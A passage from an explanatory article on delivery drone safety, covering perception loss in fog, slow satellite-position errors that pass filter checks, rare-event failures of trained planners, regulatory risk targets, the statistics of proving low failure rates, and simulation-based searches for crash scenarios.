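| 0.05 (lightest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 (heaviest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The lightest fog causes about a third of the total performance loss for the detector trained on clear pictures. A builder who tests only in clear air and thick fog would miss how early performance starts to fall.

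The comparison also gives a rough way to separate distribution shift from lost information. At a density of 0.09, training on fog recovers about two-thirds of what the first detector lost, so most of that loss came from the lack of fog in its training data. At the heaviest setting, it recovers only 13 percent, probably because the fog has removed most of what any detector would need.

The exact figures depend on how the fog was generated, and here it was thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were. With evenly spread fog, the score of the detector trained on clear pictures followed a curve of the same shape but fell less severely, from 0.492 at the lightest setting to 0.114 at the heaviest. In an earlier benchmark that Levy Birkental and colleagues cite, torrential rain halved the score of the same type of detector on an easier measure, and heavy motion blur cut it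 by 77 percent.

At a density of 0.07, the detector found 38 percent of the drones, down from 92 percent in clear air, but the boxes it still drew were about as accurate as before. A planner that relied on this detector would receive an accurate list of obstacles with most of the entries missing, and would have no way to tell the missed drones from open sky.

### Position errors that pass the check

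State estimation usually involves no training data, so distribution shift in the strict sense does not apply. It does rest on assumptions about how sensors go wrong, and unusual places can violate them. Before the Kalman filter uses a satellite fix, it checks the fix against its own prediction:

mismatch = measured position − predicted position

accept the fix if the mismatch is smaller than gate × expected spread

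The spread reflects the normal uncertainty of the measurement and the prediction, and the gate is a number that engineers choose. PX4's source code sets the assumed noise in a satellite position to at least 0.5 m, and tlab-uav's *px4 ecl ekf*, a setup guide, recommends a gate of 5. With those settings, the filter accepts any mismatch up to at least 2.5 m (5 × 0.5 m).

This check works well against sudden errors. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* gives the example of a satellite position that jumps while the accelerometers show no sudden acceleration. The filter can reject the jump because the drone can't have moved that way.

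Reflected signals can produce an error that changes more slowly. A satellite receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. If a building blocks the direct path, the receiver may pick up a reflection from a wall across the street instead. For a satellite 40 degrees above the horizon and a wall 15 m behind the drone, squarely facing the satellite, the reflected signal travels about 23 m further than the direct one would. This extra distance grows by 1.5 m for each metre the drone moves away from the wall, so the error changes smoothly.

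To measure multipath and non-line-of-sight errors, Peretic, Christie and colleagues drove two receivers six times along the same streets in downtown Boston (*Empirical Analysis of Multipath and Non-Line-of-Sight Errors on Receiver Measurements*, 2025). The average distance error was half a metre or less for satellites in direct view. For blocked satellites, it was 53 m on one receiver and 23 m on the other. A standard Kalman filter assumes that errors average zero, but these did not. The receivers were on a car, so errors should be much smaller for a drone at cruising height, but they may not be for one descending between tall buildings.

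A satellite receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, so an error in one distance can shift the calculated position by more or less than the error itself. *Geometrical portrait of Multipath error propagation in GNSS Direct Position Estimation* (2025) describes a field test in which a distance error of 39.7 m produced a position error of 46.1 m.

A small example shows how a slow drift gets past the check. Suppose the motion sensors are perfect, but reflections push the satellite position 0.1 m further from the truth at every update. The filter has a gain of 0.2, so it corrects its prediction by a fifth of the mismatch each time. The remaining four-fifths carries over, and the next update adds another 0.1 m:

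next mismatch = 0.8 × current mismatch + 0.1 m

The mismatch stops growing when it reaches 0.5 m, because a fifth of 0.5 m equals the 0.1 m that each update adds. From then on, each update moves the filter's estimate 0.1 m further from the truth.

| Updates | Error in satellite position | Mismatch at the check | Error in estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.02 m |
| 10 | 1.0 m | 0.45 m | 0.64 m |
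| 20 | 2.0 m | 0.49 m | 1.60 m |
| 50 | 5.0 m | 0.50 m | 4.60 m |

At five updates a second, the estimate is 4.6 m off after ten seconds, which is more than the 10 feet of clearance that the imaginary drone in the first section needs around a drop point. The mismatch never exceeds a fifth of the limit, although a single jump of 5 m would have been twice the limit.

Engineers could tighten the gate, but to catch this drift they would have to set the limit below 0.5 m. If ordinary satellite noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the filter would then reject about a third of its good fixes. Real filters also compare their own velocity estimate with the satellite velocity, which helps against faster drifts. But this drift is only half a metre per second, no more than the noise value set for that measurement in PX4's source code.

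Other safeguards have the same gap. PX4 directly measures the drift of the satellite position and sets a limit of 0.1 metres a second, but it measures this drift only when the drone is stationary. It can also run several filters at once and pick the most consistent. Those filters differ only in their motion sensors and compasses, so a false satellite position can mislead all of them, which is known as a common-cause failure.

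The filter can also accept a false measurement if it persists. If the satellite position disagrees with the prediction for about seven seconds, ArduPilot's filter resets its estimate to the satellite position. The designers did this because predictions from motion sensors alone drift quickly and the satellite position is usually accurate. But in the rare cases when it is wrong, the reset puts the full error into the estimate in one step.

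The check can also make the filter reject good data. According to PX4's documentation, this may happen when a drone flies over an obstacle and the measured distance to the ground changes abruptly.

No general formula removes reflection errors. Satellite clock errors and atmospheric delays affect everyone in a region in a similar way, so providers can publish corrections. But reflections depend on the walls around each receiver, as *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues, 2026) explains. The methods it surveys use signal quality, 3D city maps, cameras or lidar to try to identify which satellites are in direct view, and then exclude or down-weight the rest. The map-based methods need up-to-date maps, so they can fail when a new building goes up, much as Amazon's survey failed because of the new crane.

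### What a planner learns from ordinary flights

A trained planner typically works from a short list of numbers, but small errors in those numbers can change its output sharply. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a pole. It should swerve left if the pole appears to be 10 cm right of the flight line, and right if the pole appears to be 10 cm left of it. An error of 20 cm therefore reverses the command. Either swerve is safe if the drone completes it, but if the estimate keeps switching sides, the swerves can cancel out and leave the drone heading for the pole. An engineer who writes a planner by hand can add a rule to stick with the first choice, whereas a trained planner does this only if its training rewarded it.

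In training, the planner in Panda's simulated drone gained points for progress toward the goal and for arriving, and lost points for flying too close to an obstacle, high speed, abrupt changes of command and collisions. The penalty on abrupt changes should discourage flicker, but training maximises the expected total score, and rare situations contribute little to it.

Suppose a planner loses 100 points for a collision, and a certain pattern of gusts causes a collision in an average of 1 in 10,000 training flights. Learning to survive those gusts would raise the planner's average score by 0.01 points per flight. A slightly straighter route might add 0.1 points to every flight, so training rewards the straighter route ten times as much. If the developers run only 5,000 training flights, there is a 61 percent chance that the gusts never occur. The planner can finish training with an excellent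 average score and still crash every time it meets those gusts.

Engineers can avoid this problem with model predictive control. The software uses a mathematical model of the drone to predict many possible paths, picks the best one that respects the safety limits, flies its first step and repeats. Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues (2026) consider this easier to inspect and certify than a planner trained by trial and error, in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*. But the model's hand-written assumptions can be as narrow as training data, and the researchers add that performance can drop badly when the real drone or the wind differs from the model.

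Panda, at Cranfield University, also tested this planner with false positions. In simulation, the drone completed about 98 percent of its missions under normal conditions. With certain errors in its satellite positions, it completed only 28 to 29 percent, and the median collision rate rose from 2 percent to between 70 and 72 percent. A monitor that examined whole flights raised an alarm in only 10 to 15 percent of flights with these errors, although it had done so in nearly every flight with a cruder disturbance. Over short stretches of flight, detection was barely better than guessing.

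Panda searched for errors that were both harmful and hard to detect, so it can't show how often a drone would encounter them by chance. But it shows that a position error can pass the statistical checks and still make most flights fail. These failures are not due only to the trained planner, because a hand-written planner given a badly wrong position would also hit obstacles.

### How parts that pass their tests can fail together

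In Panda's study, the planner had a 98 percent success rate and the estimator's inputs looked statistically normal, so a test team that examined each part separately could have approved both. The problem was in the connection between them, because the planner's twelve inputs included positions and velocities but no measure of their uncertainty. Even if the estimator had computed a large uncertainty, the planner could not have received it and left more room.

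Small errors can also add up. Imagine a drone whose perception software maps a lamp post to within 1 m. The drone descends between buildings, where its estimated position may drift by up to 1.5 m and gusts may push it up to 1 m off its path. The planner leaves 3 m of clearance. Each part meets its specification, but if all three errors shift the drone toward the post, they total 3.5 m and the drone hits it.

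The three errors tend to be large at the same time near a tall building, which can reflect satellite signals, make the wind gusty and put the lamp post in deep shadow, all at the same spot. Engineers often combine errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 2.1 m here, so 3 m would seem plenty. But that method is only sound for independent errors, and a collision near the building is much more likely than it predicts. To find these failures, a team has to test the whole drone, or a simulation of it, near tall buildings in wind and poor light.

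### Would more data or a larger model solve it?

Many people in machine learning would say that training bigger models on far more pictures would reduce these problems, because fewer situations would be unfamiliar. Progress in estimating distance from pictures is good evidence for this view. According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), early models did poorly outside their training data, and models trained on tens of millions of images did dramatically better on unfamiliar scenes. Researchers call these foundation models, meaning large models with broad training that others can adapt to many tasks. *ZipDepth* (2026) reports that one of them, Depth Anything, was trained on about 62 million unlabelled images.

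Images taken from drones are hard for these models, and so far scale alone has not solved the problem. *UAVScenes* (2025) found that most such models were inaccurate from a drone's viewpoint. Song and colleagues got a similar result a year later with newer models. On aerial pictures of cities, Depth Anything 3, a successor to the model with 62 million images, placed 0.0 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, even when given the camera's specifications. Large errors also occur at ground level. In *FoundationGeo* (2026), UniDepth had an average error of 57 percent on one set of ground-level scenes, and another leading model did much worse on driving scenes than elsewhere.

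Those zeros exaggerate the weakness in one respect. When Song and colleagues used Depth Anything 3 to reconstruct scenes from internet drone videos, the model got the shapes roughly right but the size wrong, and they corrected the scale by hand using known distances between landmarks. On a drone, a reliable height sensor might supply the missing scale, but if that sensor were faulty, both the height reading and the distance estimates would be wrong.

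Adding the right data worked much better than adding more of the same. Song and colleagues further trained a foundation model called MoGe2 on at most 63,000 aerial pictures, about a thousandth of the 62 million used to train Depth Anything, plus a small share of ground-level pictures. MoGe2's score on city scenes rose from 5.1 to 89.3 percent. This is strong evidence that developers can repair a known distribution shift with relatively little data.

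This is weaker evidence about shifts that nobody has identified yet. The same adapted model reached only 54 percent on both farmland and the internet videos, which its city score would not have shown. Farmland was perhaps difficult because crops repeat the same texture and offer few landmarks, while the videos were more varied than the model's training pictures. A rival model without the adaptation did slightly better on farmland, and Song and colleagues suspect that its training data happened to include similar scenes.

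Further training can make a model worse at tasks it already did well. When Song and colleagues let training adjust every number in the model, its accuracy on aerial pictures rose, but its score on ground-level scenes fell from 77 to 57 percent. Adding a small set of adjustable numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged avoided this loss. The fog-trained detector also scored 9 percent lower in clear air. Drones fly in clear air most of the time, so fog training could increase the total number of missed obstacles even as it reduces the number missed in fog.

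Bolck and colleagues suggest that models combining vision and language could also help, by using context to filter out implausible detections and make failures less abrupt. That could prevent some false alarms, and such a model might recognise that a person on a ladder is about to climb down. But Bolck and colleagues point out that these models lack an explicit understanding of cause and effect, which limits how reliably they can predict the results of an action. The researchers report no flight test of the idea and call for large-scale trials in realistic conditions.

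Even a very capable model would work from the same sensor data. If a cable covers a quarter of a pixel against a hedge, the perception software may not detect it, and the model would have nothing to interpret. The drone also keeps moving while the model processes a scene. If that takes one second, an MK30 at its top cruising speed will have flown 33 m.

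## Setting a failure target and counting the flights needed to show it

Some failures will remain even with better sensors and larger models, so a drone's builder has to decide how many are tolerable. That depends heavily on how much the drone flies. FLYING reported that Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, one crash per million deliveries would mean 500 crashes a year.

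Growth also changes which failures matter. Suppose a drone model has one common fault that causes a crash on 1 in 10,000 flights, and a thousand rare situations that each cause a crash on 1 in 100 million. A base with 365,000 flights a year would have about 40 crashes, all but three or four of them from the common fault. Engineers would soon find and fix that fault. Every remaining crash would then come from a rare situation, nearly always a different one, and fixing one cause would remove only a thousandth of the remaining risk. At 500 million flights a year, the repaired drones would still crash 5,000 times.

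Koopman describes the same problem in self-driving cars. He says companies have learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and that the useful question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Answering that requires quantifying the remaining risk.

### From a rare situation to an injured person

For any one situation, the rate of harm is a product of four factors:

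serious injuries per delivery = how often the situation occurs × chance that the drone fails in it × chance that the failing drone hits someone × chance that the hit causes a serious injury

Suppose a cable hangs over the drop point on 1 in 1,000 deliveries, and the drone strikes it on 1 in 500 of those. That makes one strike per 500,000 deliveries. If 1 in 75 strikes ends with the drone hitting a person, and half of those hits cause a serious injury, there is one serious injury per 75 million deliveries. At Amazon's planned volume, that is six or seven a year. The drone's total injury rate is the sum of the rates for all such situations.

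Each factor can be reduced in a different way. Customers could report cables before their first delivery, developers could improve the detector, the drone could keep further from people, and a parachute could soften the fall. Halving any one factor halves the harm, so a builder can start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. For example, the average number of people outdoors is the wrong figure for a cable strike, because the strike happens in the garden of a customer who may have come out to watch the delivery.

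For the drone as a whole, Lum and Tsukada (2016), in *UAS Reliability and Risk Analysis*, give a formula that reduces to this for people outdoors:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × impact area × people outdoors per km² × chance that a hit is fatal

The impact area is the patch of ground where a standing person would be hit. It is longer for a drone that comes down at a shallow angle, because the drone can hit someone's head well before it reaches the ground:

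impact area = (drone width + person's width) × (drone length + person's height ÷ tan(descent angle) + person's width)

Lum and Tsukada give the example of a foam survey plane flying over farmland in Washington state. They assume that it fails once every ten flight hours, that two people per square kilometre are outdoors, and that 5 percent of hits are fatal. With a 1.2 m fuselage and a person 1.8 m tall, the formula gives about 0.6 deaths per million flight hours. The death rate is low despite the frequent failures because so few people are underneath the plane.

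The inputs are different for a delivery drone over a suburb. Those below are assumptions, except for the drone's size, which is that of Amazon's MK27-2 as listed in the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022).

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 per 300,000 deliveries, within the range estimated earlier from public reports |
| Flight time | 10 minutes per delivery, which makes 20 crashes per million flight hours |
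| Impact area | 33 m², for a drone 2 m wide and 1.7 m long that comes down at 10 degrees |
| People | 1,500 per km², with a tenth of them outdoors |
| Chance that a hit is fatal | 100 percent |

About 1 crash in 205 would then kill someone, or 0.1 deaths per million flight hours. This rate depends strongly on where the crashes happen. If every crash were a vertical fall into a 400 m² garden with one person in it, 1 in 75 would be fatal, and the rate would rise to 0.27.

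### Does it matter when a small drone fails?

One objection to these calculations is that drones are small, carry nobody and usually land on grass. This objection has some support. In the suburban example, 204 of 205 crashes hit no one, and the published accounts of MK30 crashes report no deaths.

The objection is strongest for drones that really are small. According to Rupprecht Law, US rules allow some flights over people if the drone weighs under 250 grams, or if its impact is equivalent to that of a solid object with less than 11 foot-pounds of energy in one category or 25 in another. Twenty-five foot-pounds is the energy of a 25-pound weight dropped one foot.

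Delivery drones far exceed that limit. Wing's Hummingbird weighs about 15 pounds, according to the FAA (2024), so it reaches 25 foot-pounds after falling 20 inches. A fully loaded MK30 at its top cruising speed has about 14,800 foot-pounds, nearly 600 times the limit. A drone that crumples transfers only part of its energy, but crumpling is unlikely to make up that difference, so such an aircraft has to fail rarely to be safe.

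A crash can also start a fire. FLYING reports that both MK30s that hit the crane in Tolleson had battery fires. A burning battery on a dry roof could do more harm than the fall. A drone can also hit a helicopter with people in it. At the two chances worked out above, 500 crashes a year would hit between two and seven people.

### Choosing the target

Regulators have published targets for this kind of risk. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, set out version 2.5 of its method for assessing the risk of drone operations in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has since added that version to its guidance in *Regular update of the AMC and GM to Commission Implementing Regulation*.

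SORA's target for the ground is less than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the operation. For the air, it is less than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and less than one per billion where air traffic controllers are. JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aviation does.

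The suburban drone, at 0.1 deaths per million hours, meets the ground target with room to spare. A builder can also work backwards from the target to a failure rate:

allowed crashes per hour = allowed deaths per hour ÷ chance that a crash kills someone

If the chance is 1 in 205, the drone can be allowed to crash up to 205 times per million flight hours, or once every 4,900 hours. If it crashes only into occupied gardens, the limit is once every 13,300 hours. SORA makes a similar conversion by sorting operations into six levels, each with its own maximum rate of losing control.

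These limits are surprisingly loose because a target per flight hour doesn't cap the total number of deaths. Half a billion ten-minute deliveries a year take 83 million flight hours. A fleet flying that much and exactly meeting SORA's ground target would kill 83 people a year, in about 17,000 crashes. No city seems likely to accept that, even if the rate per hour matched crewed aviation.

A builder planning for that scale should therefore also set a yearly limit and use the stricter of the two. Allowing one expected death a year across the whole fleet means no more than one crash per 410,000 flight hours, or about one per 2.4 million deliveries. That is about 80 times stricter than the limit derived from SORA for the same suburb.

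SORA's targets also cover only deaths and collisions with crewed aircraft, not broken bones, damaged roofs or power cuts. JARUS has a practical reason for counting deaths, since authorities rarely miss one. But a company that tracked only deaths would record nothing from its first few hundred crashes, so it needs a failure target too.

EASA proposed a limit of one catastrophic failure per 100 million flight hours for operations at SORA's highest level. Several commenters called such limits arbitrary and overly conservative compared with crewed aviation, and EASA replied that the limits follow from SORA's targets. Another question is how anyone could show that a drone meets such a limit.

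### How many clean hours a target takes

Suppose a drone has a constant failure rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that it flies n hours without a failure is:

(1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn)

After n clean hours, the true rate might still be high and the testers lucky. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which such luck would have had only a 5 percent chance:

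e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20, or about 3

r = 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours.

Amazon reported roughly 6,000 flights a day in November 2026. At that rate, three million flight hours would take more than eight years. At 500 million deliveries a year, they would take 13 days, but the drones would be flying over people's homes before anyone knew whether they met the target.

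Looser targets are much more practical. Showing that drones crash no more than once per 4,900 hours takes about 15,000 hours without a crash, or two weeks of flying at Amazon's reported volume. Showing that they meet the yearly limit of one expected death takes 1.2 million hours, or a little over three years at that volume.

A single failure makes the test longer. It raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4.7 million hours in total to show a rate of at most one failure per million hours.

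Good drones can also fail under this rule. A drone that exactly meets the target has only a 5 percent chance of finishing the test without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. A company that plans only the minimum test hours should expect to fail unless its drone is far safer than the target.

### Where testing runs out

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish very low failure rates for software. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours, SORA's figure for collisions in controlled airspace, takes three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand drones flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours.

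Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the software and multiplying the versions' failure rates. As with the MK27's landing sensors, multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, and separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

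Calculating the rate from individual parts also requires measurements. Project Altiscope's *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk* describes a diagram of how motor failures, bad weather, lost signals and human errors combine into a crash. The researchers did not have exact failure rates for the components, so they assumed values, including 0.01 for each of four weather hazards, and weather came out as one of the main causes of crashes. The diagram is still useful for finding what to measure.

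Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli's in the same year, by a different route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect next. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after n clean hours:

chance of m more clean hours = n ÷ (n + m)

After a fleet has flown three million hours without a failure, the chance that it will fly another three million without one is one half. If it will fly 83 million hours in the next year, the chance of no failures that year is 3.5 percent.

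The usual reply is that engineers already have evidence from earlier models' flight records, code reviews and laboratory tests, and can use Bayesian statistics to combine it with the new flights. Simulation can quickly add more evidence if the simulator is realistic enough.

Suppose the engineers judge in advance that there is a 90 percent chance that the drone is good, with one crash per 10 million hours, and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that causes one crash per 100,000 hours. A good drone gets through 300,000 hours without a crash 97 percent of the time, and a flawed one 5 percent of the time. After a clean test:

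chance of a flaw = (0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.97) = 0.6 percent

The expected crash rate is now 0.16 per million hours, below one per million, after a tenth of the flight hours that the rule of three requires.

Most of this saving comes from the engineers' assumption that a flaw, if there was one, would cause crashes often enough to show up in the test. If it would cause only one crash per 500,000 hours, the same crash-free test lowers the probability of a flaw from 10 percent to only 6 percent. The engineers also need a basis for their initial 90 percent confidence that there was no flaw. Littlewood and Strigini argued that anyone who ends a feasible test confident of an extremely low failure rate must have been nearly that confident at the start.

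Bayesian methods therefore seem worth using for a target around one failure per million hours, where relevant records can replace some of the flying. They help much less with a target of one per billion, because no drone has a record long enough to justify the starting assumption.

### Situations nobody has met yet

We also can't tell from a clean record how many kinds of situation the drone has yet to meet. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out a simple way to estimate this using the number of kinds seen exactly once.

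Suppose a team reviews 10,000 flights and sorts everything unusual into kinds, such as a kite, a person on a ladder or a hot-air balloon. Twelve kinds occurred once each. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next flight brings a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of flights = 12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12 percent

To see why this works, imagine moving each of the 10,000 flights in turn to the end of the list. In 12 cases, the last flight would show something that none of the others had. The next real flight should therefore have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing something new.

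At 6,000 flights a day, 0.12 percent is about seven new kinds a day. The rate falls as the list grows, and the speed of that fall is a good measure of how long the tail is. If only 12 kinds still have a single sighting after 100,000 flights, the chance of seeing a new kind on the next flight has fallen tenfold. If 90 kinds do, the chance is still 0.09 percent, and ten times as much flying has reduced it by only a quarter. Koopman expects something like this long tail for self-driving cars, but a drone operator can check its own logs instead of assuming it.

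Most surprises are harmless. If the drone crashes in 1 in 100 new kinds of situation, a 0.12 percent chance of meeting one on each flight means about one crash per 83,000 flights. But that 1 in 100 is hard to measure, since by definition nobody has tested the drone in those situations.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the flights. A reviewer who records kites and balloons separately will find more kinds than one who records "object in the air". Two situations are worth separating when the software might respond to them differently. The estimate also can't include anything the drone failed to record. If the drone passes a cable that no camera picks up, the flight goes into the log as ordinary.

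### What an update or a new city does to the evidence

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that future flights will be like past ones. A new city can break this assumption even if the drone stays the same. Amazon discovered its dust problem in the Arizona desert, after testing the MK30 in Oregon.

Suppose a drone has shown a rate of one failure per million hours in its first city, and in the second city it spends 5 percent of its time in blowing dust, which it has never met. The old record covers the other 95 percent. If the drone fails once per 1,000 hours in dust, its overall rate in the new city is:

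0.95 × 1 per million + 0.05 × 1,000 per million = about 51 per million

Three million hours without a failure in the first city could not have revealed this increase. Before opening in the new city, it would be more useful to list the conditions that the first city never had and test the drone in them.

A software update raises the same problem everywhere at once. Before the Pendleton crashes, for example, any failure-free hours flown on the older software gave no evidence about the new altitude settings. Strictly, the count goes back to zero after every change. Few companies could work under that rule, and it would discourage them from fixing faults.

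Engineers usually try to keep some of the earlier evidence instead. If they change only the code that opens the parcel doors, and can show that no other code depends on it, most of the evidence about altitude sensing should still apply. This is harder to argue for a learned component, because retraining it on fog or cables can also change its outputs on clear days. A team could count only a fraction of its old hours, so that at 10 percent, three million hours would count as 300,000. The fraction is a judgement, though, and a company with a launch date has a reason to set it too high.

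Flight hours also provide less evidence when the conditions are similar. If a thousand drones each fly for an hour on the same calm afternoon, they log a thousand hours but test the software in only one kind of weather.

### What the FAA's flight tests can show

The FAA has approved drone designs using a test of this kind, called durability and reliability testing, in which a drone must complete a set number of flight hours without a serious failure. The test is for drones that the FAA considers low-risk. They must stay below 400 feet, keep away from open-air crowds and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of energy. That limit is a thousand times the highest energy limit for flying over people.

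ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) explains how to plan the tests. The maker flies at least three identical aircraft and keeps their hardware and software unchanged throughout. The flights must represent the drone's real work and include the extremes of weight, temperature, wind and battery charge. In separate tests, the maker deliberately cuts off a motor, the satellite signal or the radio link.

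The definition of failure is strict. For Amazon's MK27-2, the FAA counted any collision, any loss of control and any emergency landing outside the recovery area. A parachute landing in a park would count as a failure even if it hurt nobody. The FAA said there was no acceptable percentage of failures.

The criteria do not give the number of hours. The FAA says only that it depends on the planned operation, so a drone used on crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same aircraft delivering parcels in a city. When a commenter asked whether the tests were meant to show that a drone met a numerical safety target, the FAA's reply did not name one. But for any number of hours flown without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

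| Clean flight hours | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, for 500 million ten-minute deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per 100 hours | 830,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 83,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 8,300 |
| 3 million | 1 per million hours | 83 |

A few thousand flight hours can therefore expose a bad motor or a battery that wears out early, but they can't show that a drone is ready for half a billion deliveries.

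Drones get much less test flying than that at their operating limits. ASTM's plan often requires a minimum of three flights at each limit, and only one exposure to the strongest permitted wind. A drone that crashed on one in four flights at its maximum temperature would still complete all three flights 42 percent of the time. The FAA requires tests in the worst combinations of conditions, which is the right place to look for failures in a drone that passes at each limit separately. But one or two flights in each combination will reliably catch only the failures that happen nearly every time.

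The tests may also miss the kind of obstacle that caused the Tolleson crashes. A maker must demonstrate that its drone can detect and avoid obstacles only if it asks the FAA to approve that ability. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to require the demonstration in all cases, but the FAA refused, saying there are other ways to reduce the risk of collision.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the flight count after one failure if the maker had found the cause and shown that a repair worked. This is reasonable for a cracked bracket but less convincing for a learned component, where a repair may not work. Koopman mentions a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's self-driving cars to stop for school buses.

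Restarting the test after a failure lets a maker keep trying until it gets lucky. A drone that fails once per 1,000 hours has a 5 percent chance of passing a 3,000-hour test, but over 14 attempts its chance of passing at least once is more than 50 percent. To guard against this, the FAA requires that once an aircraft has begun the test, all its flights go into the report. The agency kept its demand for failure-free hours and chose to settle the details with each applicant.

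Few companies got far enough to argue about a restart. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a university study for the FAA, followed several applicants through the process. The first estimate was 90 days. After two and a half years, the researchers knew of only a few companies that had reached the flight tests. Meanwhile, the FAA changed the basis for the required hours from population density to a "reliability category", which disrupted the applicants' budgets and test plans.

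Under the proposed Part 108, makers would mostly show that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of going through traditional certification, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. How much failure-free flying a new delivery drone has completed would then depend largely on what those standards require.

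## Searching simulated flights for crashes

Under ASTM's plan, a drone might fly only once in its strongest permitted wind, because real flights take time and a crash destroys an aircraft. A simulated crash takes only a few minutes of computing, so testers can search for crashes by choosing the obstacle positions and wind conditions that the software is likely to handle worst. The search produces a list of failures to repair but not a failure rate, because it finds far more failures than a customer would encounter. Estimating the probability of each failure requires other methods.

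### Turning operating conditions into numbers

Testers have to translate the drone's operating conditions into parameters for a simulator, each a number with a minimum and maximum value. A wind limit of 20 knots might become three parameters: an average speed from 0 to 20 knots, a direction and a gust strength. The *UAV Testing Competition Dataset*, a public collection of simulated flights, records wind in much this way, along with the position and size of each obstacle and autopilot settings such as the takeoff height.

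*Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2024) presents Aerialist, a test bench that automatically builds a simulated world from a list of parameters, starts the autopilot, flies the mission and saves the log. The autopilot is the same code that would run on a real drone. The simulator sends it artificial sensor readings and moves a virtual aircraft according to its motor commands. Engineers call this software-in-the-loop testing.

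Some combinations of permitted values make no sense, such as a building on top of the takeoff point or a wall with no way around it. Failing such a test reveals nothing about the drone, so testers also need rules about which values can go together.

Simulating every possible flight is impractical even with a small set of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, which would take one computer about 95,000 years at five minutes per simulation.

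### Measuring how close a flight came to a crash

Recording only whether the drone crashed would give a search little to work with, because most flights don't end in a crash and would all get the same result. A distance is more useful:

clearance = smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle at any moment of the flight

If moving a wall cuts the clearance from 4 m to 3 m, moving it further is worth trying, even though both flights were safe. In most of the research described here, a test counts as critical when the clearance is below 1.5 m, a limit that researchers chose based on the size of their test drone. An aircraft as large and fast as the MK30 would need a larger limit.

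Clearance doesn't capture some kinds of failure. A drone that hovers in front of a wall until its battery runs out keeps a safe distance, so testers also need a time limit.

### Two boxes and one drone

Most of this research tries to make PX4-Avoidance fail. This open-source module steers drones around obstacles. It measures distances with a front-facing pair of cameras and plans a new path every tenth of a second, comparing many short paths and preferring those that point toward the goal. Its rules are hand-written, so the crashes below are not failures of a trained model.

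Suppose the drone has to fly straight across a field containing two box-shaped obstacles. Five numbers describe each box (two for its dimensions, two for the position of its centre and one for its rotation), so the whole test can be written as a list of ten numbers.

Shrinah and Eder (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* that two boxes are enough to make a trap for a drone. The first box lies across the route at an angle, with a third of its length on one side of the route and two-thirds on the other. The drone goes around the shorter side, because that keeps it pointed closer to the goal, and then turns back toward its route. A second box, at right angles to the first, stops the drone from turning wide, so it has to follow an S-shaped path close to both boxes.

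A search can find such a trap without prior information about it. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first box is already in place and the second starts too far to the right to affect the flight. The search moves the second box sideways, at first in steps of 4 m.

| Second box moved left by | Clearance | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3.4 m | Try 4 m in each direction |
| −4 m (to the right) | 3.4 m | Discard |
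| 4 m | 2.6 m | Keep and continue left |
| 8 m | 1.3 m | Keep, since the test is now critical |
| 12 m | 3.0 m | Discard and halve the step to 2 m |
| 10 m | 1.9 m | Discard |
| 6 m | 1.8 m | Discard and halve the step to 1 m |
| 7 m | 0.6 m | Keep |

At 12 m the boxes are so close together that the drone safely flies around both. The dangerous positions are those where the gap looks just wide enough to fly through. The search then does the same with the other numbers, always starting from the worst test so far.

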